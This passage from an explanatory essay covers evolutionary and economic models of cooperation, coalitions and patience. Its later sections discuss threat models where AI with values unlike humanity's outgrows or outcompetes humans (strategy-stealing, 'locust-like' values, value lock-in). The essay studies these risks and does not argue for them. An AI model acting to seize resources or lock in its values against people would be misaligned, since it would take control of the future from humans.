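So far the agents' behaviour has been fixed. Alger and Weibull instead let preferences evolve. Agents choose whatever their preferences recommend, given correct beliefs about the population, but the resulting payoffs determine which preferences spread. Nobody can see a partner's preferences. The type that emerges, which they call *homo moralis*, maximises

(1 − κ) × own payoff, given what the partner does + κ × own payoff if the partner did the same.

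The weight κ is the degree of morality. At κ = 0 the agent is selfish, and at κ = 1 it follows Kant's rule of acting as it would want everyone to act. In the donation game, helping changes this sum by (1 − κ)(−c) + κ(b − c) = κb − c, so an agent helps if κ exceeds c/b, which is one third here.

They prove that selection favours agents whose κ equals r, where r is measured while newcomers are still rare. If agents of this type always have a single best choice, they resist every rare newcomer that behaves differently. A population that reliably behaves in some other way can be invaded, provided that any preference can arise. Selfish agents are therefore vulnerable at r = 0.4. At r = 0.2, the favoured type (κ = 0.2) refuses to help, just as a selfish agent does, so selection can't separate the two.

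The donation game can't distinguish morality from altruism either. An altruist who adds a fraction α of its partner's payoff to its own helps when α exceeds one third, the same threshold as for κ. Alger and Weibull describe another game, suggested by Ariel Rubinstein, in which the two differ. Players earn something only if they choose different actions, and then the one who chose A gets 2 and the one who chose B gets 1. In a country where everyone plays A, altruistic and selfish visitors both play B, so their hosts earn 2. A fully moral visitor picks the strategy that would be best if both players used it, which is to choose at random, so its host earns only 1 on average and would do better with a selfish visitor. A modeller whose agents are prosocial by preference should therefore specify the preference, because "cares about others" covers types that behave differently.

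### When only the top score counts

Hamilton's rule compares averages. Suppose r = 0.4 and the two types are equally common. Cooperators then meet a cooperator 70% of the time, and defectors meet one 30% of the time. Cooperators earn 2 × 0.7 − 1 × 0.3 = 1.1 on average and defectors earn 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so selection on averages favours cooperators. But no cooperator can score more than 2, while the 30% of defectors who met a cooperator score 3. If everyone copies the top scorer, the next generation consists entirely of defectors. More assortment rarely prevents this in a large population, because a single mixed pair gives a defector the top score.

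Many contests are less extreme than this, with several winners in separate markets. Dekel and Scotchmer (1999), in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, study a rule that covers these cases. Agents form random groups of a given size, and the highest scorer in each group produces all of that group's successors. Applying their rule to the donation game, with each agent playing once before the contest and the types starting at 50% each, gives:

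| Agents in each contest | Cooperators after one generation, if r = 0.4 | r needed for cooperators to keep their 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.5% | 0.41 |
| 5 | 41% | 0.52 |
| 10 | 20% | 0.73 |
| 100 | practically 0% | 0.97 |

Even contests between two agents raise the requirement above one third, because winning by a wide margin is worth no more than winning narrowly.

Dekel and Scotchmer prove that in large enough contests, selection favours the type with the better chance of scoring at the very top of the range, whatever its average. In small contests, a safe type can win. For example, an agent that scores 2.5 with probability one third and 0.25 otherwise has only a one-third chance of beating a single rival that always scores 1. Against three or more such rivals, a one-third chance of winning is more than an equal share. The theorem assumes that a type's scores don't depend on who else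 is present, so it doesn't strictly cover the donation game, but a defector's best possible score there exceeds a cooperator's at any mix of the two.

Mutation doesn't rescue the cooperators if the whole population competes in a single contest. A lone mutant cooperator among defectors gives its partner the top score. Cooperators can return only if at least two appear in the same generation and each is paired with another cooperator.

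### More encounters before selection

The top score in these examples comes from one lucky meeting, and luck evens out if agents meet many partners before anyone is copied. Take 50 cooperators and 50 defectors, keep r = 0.4, and add up each agent's payoffs over several independent encounters:

| Encounters per agent | Chance that the top scorer is a cooperator |
|---|---|
| 1 | practically 0% |
| 5 | 21% |
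| 10 | 47% |
| 20 | 77% |
| 100 | 97% |

With enough encounters, even copying only the top scorer favours the type with the higher average score. A larger population needs more encounters because it contains more agents with unusual luck. Agents must also change partners, because a defector who meets the same unconditional cooperator a hundred times scores 300, while no cooperator can score more than 200 in that many encounters.

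Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez find in *Time Scales in Evolutionary Dynamics* that the number of encounters matters even when selection is proportional to payoff. In their model, s randomly chosen pairs play, one agent reproduces with a probability proportional to its payoff, and all payoffs return to zero. At s = 1, how well a type does against itself has no effect. If the only pair to play is two cooperators, one of them reproduces whether they earned 2 or 200, so payoffs are compared only when the pair is mixed. This gives defectors a larger advantage in the prisoner's dilemma. It can even let them win in a game where cooperating is every agent's best choice, although in a population of 100 about ten encounters between reproductions are enough to restore the usual result. In another game, where cooperating is the best choice only if the partner cooperates too, about 100 encounters are needed.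 A modeller should therefore justify the number of encounters per round of selection as carefully as r, especially when modelling firms or programs that others copy after a single success.

### Where assortment comes from, and whether it lasts

A modeller can simply set r = 0.4, but among real competitors some process has to produce that value. Unlike most other sources, kinship gives a value that stays the same as a type spreads.

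Alger and Weibull illustrate this with business students who form partnerships after graduating. A teacher changes the ethics course at one school, which converts 40 of the 100 students in a class to a new ethics, and graduates choose a classmate as their partner half the time. A convert then meets another convert with probability 0.5 × 39/99, or about 0.2, while students elsewhere almost never meet one. So r is about 0.2, which is too low for the running example, where the class would need more than 67 converts. This value also applies only while the new ethics is rare. If every school adopts the course and converts 40% of each class, converts are no more likely than anyone else to meet a convert, and r falls to about zero.

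Signals are the least reliable source, because defectors can copy them. Alger and Weibull exclude this problem by assuming that preferences are hidden and nobody chooses a partner. Suppose instead that all cooperators display a signal, and that agents are paired with someone of the same appearance 40% of the time and at random otherwise. Then r is 0.4 if no defector displays the signal, but drops to 0.33, just below the threshold, if a tenth of defectors do and the two types are equally common. With the same tenth of defectors copying it, but cooperators only 1% of the population, most agents displaying the signal are defectors, and r is 0.03.

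The impostors will also multiply, because they meet cooperators as often as cooperators do and earn one unit more than them. This is a standard weakness of tag-based cooperation, in which agents help whoever carries the same arbitrary marker. The impostors keep increasing relative to the cooperators unless displaying the signal lowers a defector's payoff by at least one unit more than it lowers a cooperator's.

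## Pooling resources and forming coalitions against a leader

Assortment requires cooperators to meet other cooperators, but agents may also gain from cooperating with partners of any type. Sharing may protect each agent from bad luck, and a group may beat a rival that none of its members could beat alone. Either effect might stop a leader from taking everything.

### Why a pool outgrows a lone agent

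*Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (Wand, Kamps and Skjold, 2024) introduces pooling with a coin toss. Heads multiplies an agent's wealth by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6, for an average gain of 5%. But one head and one tail leave the agent with 0.9 of what it started with, so its wealth typically shrinks by about 5% a round, as the poorer agent's does in the yard-sale model. If two agents toss separate coins and divide their total wealth equally after every round, they typically lose only 0.2% a round, and three agents doing the same typically gain 1.6%.

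The general formula takes two steps. Suppose that wealth changes by a random fraction x in each short period, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Over many periods these changes multiply, so typical growth depends on the average of ln(1 + x), which is close to x − x²/2. The average of x is μ and the average of x² is close to σ², which gives

typical growth alone = μ − σ²/2.

When N agents share everything equally, each receives the average of N changes. That average still has mean μ, but if the changes are independent its variance is only σ²/N, so

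typical growth in a pool = μ − σ²/(2N).

*The ergodicity solution of the cooperation puzzle* (Peters and Adamou, 2022) derives both rates for the continuous-time version of this process, where they are exact. With μ = 0.05 and σ = 0.4, a lone agent's wealth shrinks at 3% a period, while each member's wealth grows at 1% in a pair and 3% in a group of four. After 100 periods, a typical lone agent has 5% of its original wealth, and each member of a typical group of four has 20 times its original wealth.

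They infer that those who share will eventually dominate, but this can take many periods because sharing doesn't change average wealth, which grows at 5% either way. Among loners, a lucky few hold most of that wealth. *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion* (2012) explains that the average can grow exponentially while every individual history collapses. The total wealth of a million loners would keep pace with that of a million sharers for at least the first 80 periods. Loners do even better when only the richest agent wins. Among 1,000 loners and 1,000 agents in pools of four, the richest agent is more likely to be a loner for roughly the first 150 periods. A modeller who reports only typical growth will miss both effects.

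Pooling also depends on members having bad luck at different times. Peters and Adamou (2015), in *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation*, an earlier version of the argument, let each pair of members' shocks have correlation ρ. The variance of the pool's growth is then σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N, and typical growth in the running example becomes:

| Correlation ρ | Pair | Four | Very large pool |
|---|---|---|---|
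| 0 | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 1.5% | 3% |
| 0.5 | −1% | 0% | 1% |
| 1 | −3% | −3% | −3% |

Above a correlation of 0.625, no pool grows, however many members it has.

### Whether anyone will share

Suppose one agent holds 0.4 of all wealth and six others hold 0.1 each. If everyone has the same μ and σ, and the six pool their wealth while the leader stays alone, each member of the pool typically catches up with the leader in about 21 periods. But leaders are often ahead because their wealth grows faster. Peters and Adamou also show that when all agents have the same σ, an agent gains by joining a pool of any size if its μ exceeds the others' by less than σ²/2, which is 8 percentage points here. A leader with a larger advantage in μ grows faster alone.

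In *Evolution of cooperation in networked heterogeneous fluctuating environments*, Stojkoski, Karbevski and colleagues (2019) find the corresponding condition for networks of overlapping pools. Sharing by everyone is stable only if it gives a higher growth rate than the best member would achieve alone. When it doesn't, the network can split into separate clusters of sharers, some much richer than others. *The sustainability of contribution norms with income dynamics* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about groups whose members contribute part of their income to a public good. Richer members have more to gain by defecting, so the norm lasts only if the richest are willing to keep to it.

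Peters and Adamou do not model cheating, and their members cannot leave the pool. In *Stable cooperation emerges in stochastic multiplicative growth*, Fant, Mazzarisi and colleagues (2022) model two agents that put wealth into a common pool at rates of their own choosing and divide the pool equally. An agent that wants the fastest long-run growth always does best by contributing at a higher rate than its partner.

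Their formula shows what an agent loses by free riding when its partner shares at a rate of 20% of its wealth per period, with μ and σ as before. An agent that shares nothing eventually shrinks at 3% a period, just as it would alone, because it drains its partner until there is nothing left to receive. It shrinks at 0.5% if it shares at 4%, grows at 0.5% if it matches its partner's 20%, and grows at 0.4% if it shares at 36%.

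This result is less helpful to cooperators in a winner-take-all contest. Fant and colleagues prove that both agents grow at the same long-run rate as long as each shares something, however unequally they share. A stingy agent slows both equally, but it is usually the richer one. In the example, the agent that shares at 4% is ahead of its partner 89% of the time and is typically about four times as rich. Generous sharing therefore makes sense for an agent that cares about its own growth, but not for one that needs to finish first.

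Whether sharing spreads also depends on the time horizon. Fant and colleagues simulated 100 agents who met in new pairs each generation and reproduced in proportion to their final wealth. When wealth grew for 20 steps before reproduction, sharing almost disappeared, but when it grew for 2,000 steps, nearly everyone shared nearly everything. Correlated shocks reduce the gain from sharing without changing the best strategy, but even a small loss of wealth during sharing does change it. If 1% of the amount shared is lost, the best sharing rate falls from as much as possible to about 40% a period, and a pair's growth falls from 1% to 0.3%. Garcia (2025), in *The Role of Information in the Evolution and Stability of Cooperation*, adds a fixed amount of information for the two agents to divide, and finds that full sharing takes hold only if they are cooperative enough initially.

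A laboratory experiment casts doubt on risk pooling as an explanation for why people cooperate. Cooperation in repeated social dilemmas usually decays, but Vesely and Wengström found in *Increased cooperation in stochastic social dilemmas* that adding risk prevented this, whether the players' risks were independent or correlated. Sharing protects people far less against correlated risks, so something other than risk pooling was probably sustaining cooperation.

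Insurance achieves some of the same gains without anyone being generous. In the model that Wand and colleagues extend, an agent facing a gamble can pay another agent to take it over. If the gamble multiplies wealth by 2.4 or 0.4 with equal probability, an agent that wants the highest long-run growth will pay up to 2.0% of its wealth to avoid it, and an equally rich agent will accept the risk for 1.4%. Both gain at any price in between. Such contracts reduce inequality but don't remove it. Large agents emerge that insure everyone else, until they become so large that nobody can insure them and their growth slows. Wand and colleagues placed 4,096 agents on a grid where they could trade only with neighbours, and found long-lasting rich and poor neighbourhoods.

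### A coalition against the leader

In all these models, a leader can outgrow the pool but can't attack it. Suppose instead that the leader, with 0.4, fights the six others, with 0.1 each, for a prize worth 1, and that the ratio formula for contests, with a decisiveness of 5, gives each side's chance of winning. A single challenger wins about 0.1% of the time, since 0.1⁵/(0.1⁵ + 0.4⁵) = 1/1,025, while all six together win 88% of the time.

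| Challengers in the coalition | Chance of beating the leader | Gain to the last one to join, if all six share the prize | Expected share of each member, if only members share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 3% | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 19% | 0.027 | 0.064 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.051 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 75% | 0.042 | 0.151 |
| 6 | 88% | 0.022 | 0.147 |

If the sixth challenger stays out, the chance of victory falls from 88% to 75%. The six together lose an expected 0.13 of the prize, but the one who stayed out bears only a sixth of that loss, about 0.022. If each member loses 0.03 by fighting, a selfish challenger will leave the fighting to the other five. It also won't join if fewer than three others have, so a coalition of selfish agents may never start. Prosocial agents who join anyway win more often, but a selfish agent among them receives the same share of the prize without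 losing the 0.03. Cooperators lose to free riders inside the coalition for the same reason as in the donation game.

Excluding non-contributors raises the sixth challenger's gain from joining to 0.147, nearly seven times as much as before, so self-interest alone is enough to make it join. However, the other five would rather keep it out, because each expects 0.151 without it. They would accept a greater risk of defeat to share the prize among fewer members. This motive grows stronger as the contest becomes more decisive. At a decisiveness of 10, each member expects 0.181 in a coalition of five and 0.164 in a coalition of six.

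The coalition is also worthwhile only if the contest is decisive enough. At a decisiveness of 1, a lone challenger beats the leader 20% of the time and keeps the whole prize, so its expected share is 0.2, while each of six allies expects only 0.1. A highly decisive contest rewards whichever side pools better, whatever its motives, and the leader can pool too. In such a contest, the leader wins 12% of the time against all six, but if it persuades one of them to switch sides, each side has 0.5 of the resources. By promising that ally a third of the prize, the leader raises its own expected share from 0.12 to 0.33 and the ally's from 0.147 to 0.167. A model that lets challengers combine but doesn't let the leader recruit therefore favours the challengers.

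### After the leader falls

Once the six have won, four of them could turn on the other two. At a decisiveness of 5, the four would win 97% of the time, and each would expect 0.24 of the prize instead of a sixth. They might hold back for fear of being turned on next. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin apply this kind of backward reasoning to ruling coalitions.

In a simple model of a coalition, all members are equally strong, any strict majority can permanently expel the rest, no promise is binding, and everyone looks ahead. Two members are safe from each other because neither is a majority. A coalition of three won't last, because two members can expel the third and then be safe. Expelling one of four takes three votes, but the remaining three would then expel one of their own. Whoever expects to be that victim will refuse to help, so a coalition of four is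 stable. The same reasoning gives stable sizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so a winning coalition of six would shrink to four.

This limits an objection Davidson considered, that 51 of 100 equal parties may hold back from expelling the other 49 for fear of then splitting among themselves. The objection applies to a bare majority, but 64 of the 100 could expel the other 36 without that fear. However, if members differ slightly in strength and the stronger side always wins, a pair is no longer safe, and the stable sizes become 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on.

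Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose (2008), in *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution*, give their agents no foresight. They want to explain how humans went from hierarchies like those of other great apes to the egalitarian bands of hunter-gatherers. Individuals differ widely in fighting ability, and fights break out between random pairs. Others who notice a fight may join in, depending on how much affinity they feel for each fighter. Affinity rises between those who fight on the same side, and rises more if they win. It falls between opponents and fades with time.

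A coalition's strength is its members' average fighting ability times the square of their number, and its chance of winning is its share of the two sides' combined strength. Six agents of ability 1 therefore beat a leader of ability 4 in 90% of fights, much as in the example above, but a lone challenger wins 20% of the time instead of 0.1%. The rule gives more weight to numbers than to individual ability, which favours alliances of weak agents.

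Alliances appear suddenly in the simulations. A small increase in group size, or in how often individuals notice one another's fights, can take a group from no alliances to one whose members always support one another. Members of an alliance do about equally well whatever their own abilities, though some alliances can do much better than others. Gavrilets and colleagues then add births and deaths, and let the young inherit their parents' friends and enemies. Larger alliances win more fights and so leave more offspring, who join them. If inheritance is faithful enough, one alliance absorbs the whole group within several generations, and everyone does about equally well. *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* reports a similarly abrupt change in a different model.

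Only accumulated affinity stops this alliance from attacking its own members, and sometimes it isn't enough. Under some conditions, the alliance stays fairly stable while at least one outsider remains, then falls apart soon after absorbing the last one. Fights continue at the same rate, so once there are no outsiders, every fight is between allies. After the alliance falls apart, the group repeats the cycle.

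The lasting equality in other runs depends partly on the agents, unlike the five challengers above, never working out that a smaller coalition would leave each of them a larger share. Gavrilets and colleagues defend this as realistic for apes and early humans, but warn against applying the model to people today, who do weigh what they stand to gain and lose. They also speculate that hierarchy returned with the first states because control of weapons, food and information came to matter more than numbers.

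### Decisive contests without coalitions

Cooperators may not need an alliance if they are richer than their attackers. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulates 10,000 agents on a grid, each interacting with its four neighbours. When two cooperators interact, each earns 1. When a defector interacts with a cooperator, the defector earns b, which is between 1 and 2, and the cooperator earns nothing. The third type, the fighter, draws every neighbour into a contest in which both stake part of their accumulated resources and the winner takes the loser's stake. All agents lose 10% of their resources each round and tend to copy richer neighbours.

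When contests are not very decisive, fighters can live off cooperators. Suppose a fighter stakes 1 and a richer cooperator stakes 4. At a decisiveness of 0.45, the fighter wins 35% of the time and gains about 0.75 on average, but at a decisiveness of 1 it would gain nothing on average. At 0.45, fighters survive if agents stake more than about 40% of their resources. They also drive out the defectors, and cooperation survives at higher values of b than it otherwise would. In the simulations, fighters disappear at any decisiveness above about 0.6.

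De Miguel-Arribas and colleagues explain that more decisive contests favour cooperators, who produce wealth, over fighters, who only seize it, because cooperators are richer on average. But decisiveness doesn't protect cooperators from defectors, who never start a contest. Once the fighters have gone, the result depends only on b, and at high b defectors take over and the wealth runs out.

Every contest is between two agents, so no coalitions form that could turn on their own members. Cooperators can still become fighters by copying one, but they rarely do when the fighters around them are poorer. That protection might not last if fighters could combine their stakes. Two fighters who pooled against one cooperator at a time and split the winnings could outspend a victim richer than either of them, and more decisive contests would then help them too.

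## Patience and saving as a competitive advantage

In the models so far, cooperators' success depends on their interactions with other agents. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an advantage that doesn't depend on whom they meet or whether others reciprocate. In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), he argues that selection favours patience, and that people who care about the distant future mostly want it to go well for others too. Altruists would then gain influence by saving more.

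### From patience to altruism

Christiano argues that selection favours patience rather than self-interest. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people and someone who wants to fill it with copies of themselves must each survive and gather resources first, so they will behave alike for a long time. Agents gain an advantage by being willing to give up more now to shape the future. Patient investors accumulate more wealth, people who care about later generations may have more children, and politicians who care about the next century will work to have influence in it. After a thousand years, most influence will therefore belong to those who cared what would happen in a thousand years.

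Patience doesn't imply altruism, since a dynasty that wants to rule forever can be as patient as a charity. To connect the two, Christiano relies on observations about people. He thinks they judge more generously when they consider the far future, and that few want to spend much of civilisation's resources on themselves. He regards even wanting one's own nation to flourish as only a modest distortion of wanting people to flourish. He expects a bargain among humanity's long-term preferences to be worse than his own values by perhaps a factor of 10, but probably not 1,000. He concedes that his impressions come mostly from academics and intellectuals. These observations describe the population at the start, and selection for patience doesn't support them.

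Christiano argues that patience hasn't yet put altruists in charge because animals don't plan backwards from distant goals, children inherit their parents' values unreliably, and foundations drift towards the values of the staff they can hire. Machine intelligence might remove these obstacles. His argument therefore applies to agents that can plan far ahead and pass on their values intact, which today's firms and families mostly can't do.

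### A model of saving

Suppose every agent earns the same return, but patient agents keep 99% of their wealth each period and impatient agents keep 95%. Whatever the return, patient wealth grows relative to impatient wealth by a factor of 0.99/0.95, or 1.042, per period. If patient agents start with 1% of all wealth, they need a 99-fold relative gain to reach half, which takes

ln 99 / ln(0.99/0.95) = 4.595/0.0412 ≈ 111 periods.

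After another 111 periods, the patient agents hold 99% of the wealth. The impatient agents need not become poorer. With a return of 6%, their wealth still grows by 0.7% a period while their share shrinks towards zero.

The result is sensitive to the assumption of equal returns and to the drift in values that Christiano describes. If patient agents earn 5%, impatient ones can keep pace by earning 9.4%. If 1% of patient wealth passes each period to heirs or staff who keep only 95%, the patient share levels off at 75%. At 2% it settles at about half, and above 4% the patient type dies out.

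Suppose altruists own a tenth of the patient wealth, or 0.1% of all wealth, and selfish patient agents own the other nine tenths. Both groups keep 99% of their wealth each period, so the ratio between them never changes. The altruists' share rises to 10% of all wealth and stops there. If the altruists also give away 1% of their wealth each period to people in need, they keep only 98%, and their wealth halves relative to that of the selfish patient agents every 68 periods.

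Patience therefore favours agents with altruistic preferences who, for now, accumulate wealth like anyone else. An agent that gives up resources to help others now is still at a disadvantage against an equally patient agent that doesn't. Christiano might accept this, because he thinks altruists would create most of the value in the world even with only 1% of its resources. That claim is about welfare, and it could be true even if altruists lost the competition for wealth.

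### Markets also punish wrong beliefs

The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley have studied a more general version of this contest, in which traders can bet on uncertain events. In *The Market Organism* (2006), they give each trader a survival index:

ln(discount factor) − penalty for wrong beliefs.

The discount factor is the weight a trader gives to satisfaction next period relative to satisfaction now. With logarithmic utility, a trader keeps that share of its wealth, so the 0.99 and 0.95 above can serve as discount factors. The penalty is the relative entropy of the truth with respect to the trader's beliefs, which is the sum over all outcomes of the true probability times ln(true probability/believed probability). Blume and Easley prove that any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually consumes almost nothing.

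Bets on a fair coin show where the penalty comes from. Each period, traders divide their savings between heads and tails in proportion to their beliefs. Compared with a trader who bets half on each, one who expects heads 64% of the time ends up with 0.64/0.5 = 1.28 times as much after heads and 0.36/0.5 = 0.72 times as much after tails. After one head and one tail, it has about 0.92 times as much, a typical loss of 4% per toss. Since 0.99 × 0.96 is about 0.95, the mistake cancels almost all of the patient trader's advantage.

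| Patient trader's belief in heads | Penalty | Patience advantage minus penalty | Typical time from 1% of wealth to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.041 | 111 periods |
| 55% | 0.005 | 0.036 | 127 periods |
| 60% | 0.020 | 0.021 | 221 periods |
| 64% | 0.041 | 0.0004 | about 10,900 periods |
| 70% | 0.087 | −0.046 | never |

The impatient trader here believes that the coin is fair. If the patient trader's belief is about 64.1%, the two indices are equal and both traders survive, but their shares of wealth never settle. Each trader has nearly everything at some times and nearly nothing at others. A modeller who ran one simulation and stopped it at an arbitrary date could easily report a decisive victory, although neither trader wins permanently.

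The theorem makes the demanding assumption that markets are complete, meaning that traders can bet on every outcome and sell all their future income in advance. Impatient traders receive income every period but end up consuming almost nothing because they have already sold it. Workers who can't sell their future wages keep something to live on, however impatient they are. Total income must also stay within fixed bounds or grow slowly enough, and the conclusions may fail if it grows too quickly.

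This version also rules out learning. Blume and Easley's *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) allows it and finds that, other things equal, the market favours traders who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and whose initial beliefs include the truth as a possibility. Among those, it favours the ones with fewer quantities to estimate, because they learn faster. These results need not hold when markets are incomplete. In one of the paper's examples, an overly optimistic trader saves too much and comes to dominate. Saving more helps a trader in such a market whatever the motive, so the eventual winner may have saved because of mistaken beliefs rather than patience.

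Complete markets may not be desirable, because they let people with mistaken beliefs bet away everything they have. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a welfare measure for comparing financial systems when traders disagree.

### Whether altruists can copy any strategy

Christiano's claim that altruists and egoists will behave alike resembles an argument from the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, an extra move never hurts, so the second player can't have a guaranteed winning strategy. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then use it. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applies this idea to AI. Christiano supposes that whatever an AI with values unlike ours could do to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could do something analogous and gain about as much flexible influence,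 which they could later use as they like.

Most people care less about the long run than such an AI might. Christiano responds by counting only the part of human preferences that concerns the long run, which gives the AI a one-time advantage but leaves the rest of the argument intact. Wei Dai, commenting on the post, calls this too glib, because a one-time advantage could still lose humanity much of the future's value. The savings model supports Dai. Suppose AIs and humans each start with half of all wealth, and all the AIs are patient, but patient humans hold only a tenth of human wealth. Patient humans then start with 5% of all wealth and the AIs with 50%, so once the impatient humans' share vanishes, humanity is left with 5/55, or about 9%.

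Dai also suspects that an AI that respects its users' wishes will inherit their mistakes. Christiano replies that users can ask for flexible influence instead of dictating a plan, though he shares the worry that people may hand their resources to an AI with the wrong values.

In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised a different objection, that good values may be at a real disadvantage against values he calls "locust-like", which favour growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake. Coordination can in principle prevent competition that leaves everyone worse off, such as an arms race, because all sides want to avoid it. Altruists can also copy the strategy of an AI that wants to make paperclips, and bargain with it, because it will at some point stop expanding and make them. An agent with locust-like values has no other use for resources, so it will burn a whole galaxy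 to reach the next one slightly sooner, and it has no reason to agree to stop.

The land model used earlier for contests can separate the two kinds of loss. At a decisiveness of 0.5, two sides divide 100 units of land in proportion to the share of its own yield that each side spends on fighting. An altruist wants as much yield as possible left over for good uses, while a locust wants only land and spends its whole yield on fighting.

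| The altruist's rival | Share of yield the altruist spends on fighting | Altruist's land | Left for good uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another altruist, with an agreement not to fight | 0% | 50 | 50 |
| Another altruist, without an agreement | 33% | 50 | 33 |
| A locust | 41% | 29 | 17 |

Both altruists would gain from an agreement, so they can avoid the fall from 50 to 33. They can't avoid the further fall to 17, because an equal truce would require the locust to give up 21 of its 71 units of land. Copying the locust exactly would win back half the land but leave nothing for good uses.

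Carlsmith lists other ways good agents may be handicapped. They may refuse to lie or to use methods that cause suffering, have vulnerable humans to protect, or stop to reflect while others rush ahead. He concedes that the objection is slightly unfair, since it lets him pick the most awkward rival from all possible value systems. A model that includes locusts should therefore explain where they come from. One route he suggests is that agents gradually come to value power for its own sake, and selection favours those who do. He proposes keeping such values from arising or gaining power, but worries that the control this requires could itself become tyrannical.

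### A race to colonise space

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson describes how locust-like behaviour might evolve. Colonists send seeds (small, self-contained expeditions) to "oases" such as stars. A successful seed grows into a colony and launches seeds of its own. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce property rights over unsettled oases, so whoever reaches an oasis first keeps it. Colonies are independent and their values vary enough for selection to act on them. Eventually, the frontier consists of the colonists with the highest average speed, counting both travel time and the time spent growing between journeys.

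Suppose one seed in a thousand survives the journey. A colony must grow until it can launch about a thousand seeds, since with fewer its line would tend to die out. If it waits until it can launch two thousand, it can expect two surviving descendants, but they will arrive after the descendants of colonies that launched sooner. Selection therefore favours earlier departures, until each frontier colony produces on average just one successor and almost everything it built goes into the 999 seeds that fail.

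Hanson finds that, once the wave of colonisation settles into a steady pattern, these colonists have infinite patience for investments whose returns keep up with the wave. In his model, as in Christiano's, selection favours patience. But the colonists are patient only for the sake of further expansion, and an altruist who pauses to build a happy society falls behind the frontier.

An altruist could instead race as hard as anyone and use its stars only after the frontier has moved out of reach. Carrying instructions for later would slow it very little, and the race must eventually end because the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently beyond reach. The plan works if settlers can defend what they hold using few resources. If they can't, the altruist faces the locust in the land model again.

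Selection also needs many generations. *Space races*, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts Hanson's colonists, who make short hops, with settlers who travel very long distances in few generations. If expansionists gain 1% on altruists per generation, they gain about 10% over ten generations but a factor of about 21,000 over a thousand. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson argues that which personalities prevail depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate politically during a crucial era.

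### Fanatics and cautious altruists

Neil Crawford tests Christiano's optimism with the replicator equation in *Should we expect the future to be good?* (2024). Crawford calls patient people who broadly share Christiano's values "aligned longtermists" and everyone without long-term aims "shorttermists". If these are the only two groups, and aligned longtermists always spread faster, they eventually make up the whole population. Starting from 1% and spreading at a rate of 1.1 against 1, they reach 5% in about 17 time steps. (Crawford gives the figure as 7, which doesn't fit the equation.)

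Crawford then adds fanatics, who care just as much about the future but want something terrible. Aligned longtermists start at 1% of the population with a rate of 1.5, fanatics at 0.2% with a rate of 1.8, and shorttermists make up the rest with a rate of 1. The aligned group grows to just over 20% after about eight steps, when fanatics already have half the population. Its share then declines towards zero, which a model stopped at step eight would miss.

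The result follows from giving fanatics the highest rate of spread, and Crawford accepts that no fanatical group is likely to keep such a lead permanently. In an appendix example, ten fanatical groups take turns spreading at a rate of 2 and spread at 0.8 the rest of the time, while the aligned group always spreads at 1.5. Some fanatical group is growing faster than the aligned one at every step, yet the aligned group goes from 5% to more than half the population by the sixth step. Crawford thinks the important question is which group spreads fastest on average over the long run, and he sees no principled way to put probabilities on the answer.

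He considers several replies on Christiano's behalf. Impartial concern for others may appeal to more people than fanaticism does, but Nazism and Maoism spread quickly in times of fear and upheaval. Altruists may be closer to the frontier of technology, but fanatics can catch up and will be less hesitant to use it. Altruists may also reason better and compromise more readily, but fanatics are more willing to seize power by force. These exchanges don't settle which side has the advantage, but they undermine Christiano's inference from patience to altruism, because fanatics are patient too.

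Crawford also doubts that patience leads to influence at all. People who care about the long run know how badly a drastic action could turn out, so they may hold back while those with short-term aims reshape institutions for their own benefit. This objection is strongest when an action can't be undone. A cautious agent loses little by waiting in a contest of steady saving, but if someone can lock in their values permanently, they may do so before the cautious agent acts.

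Crawford adds that even a complete victory might not produce a good future, because the winners could fail to give their AI systems the values they intended, or could later regret those values. Replying to a reader in 2013, Christiano made a related concession that values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence. He put the chance of handling this well at between 50% and 90%.

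### When the leader grows too fast to catch

The same reader asked whether agents with stable long-term values could survive competition from short-sighted ones. Christiano answered that a rival unable to reason about the future could win in the long run only by doing something irreversible, such as killing everyone else. Faster-than-exponential growth makes a less violent irreversible victory possible.

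Under the growth laws described earlier, this happens when the exponent p is above 1. If agents reinvest 99% or 95% of what their wealth yields, the patient agent's speed k is 4.2% higher. To overtake, it needs

(leader's wealth ÷ patient agent's wealth)^(p−1) < 0.99/0.95.

| Exponent p | Smallest starting share from which the patient agent wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | any |
| 1.01 | 1.6% |
| 1.02 | 11% |
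| 1.05 | 30% |
| 1.1 | 40% |
| 2 | 49% |

A patient agent that starts with 1% loses if p is above 1.009. The leader's size raises its growth rate by more than patience raises its rival's, so the leader wins without having to plan, save more or attack anyone. The argument from patience therefore holds only if growth stays very close to exponential or patient agents start almost level with the leader.

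The patient agent's defeat is permanent only if fast growth continues or the leader uses its lead to shut the rival out. Suppose growth returns to a constant percentage rate after the patient agent's share has fallen to one millionth. Under the original savings model, the patient agent recovers to half of all wealth in about 335 periods, three times as long as it would have taken from 1%. This assumes that it survives that long and that the leader still respects its property.

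## Building the simulation and checking it

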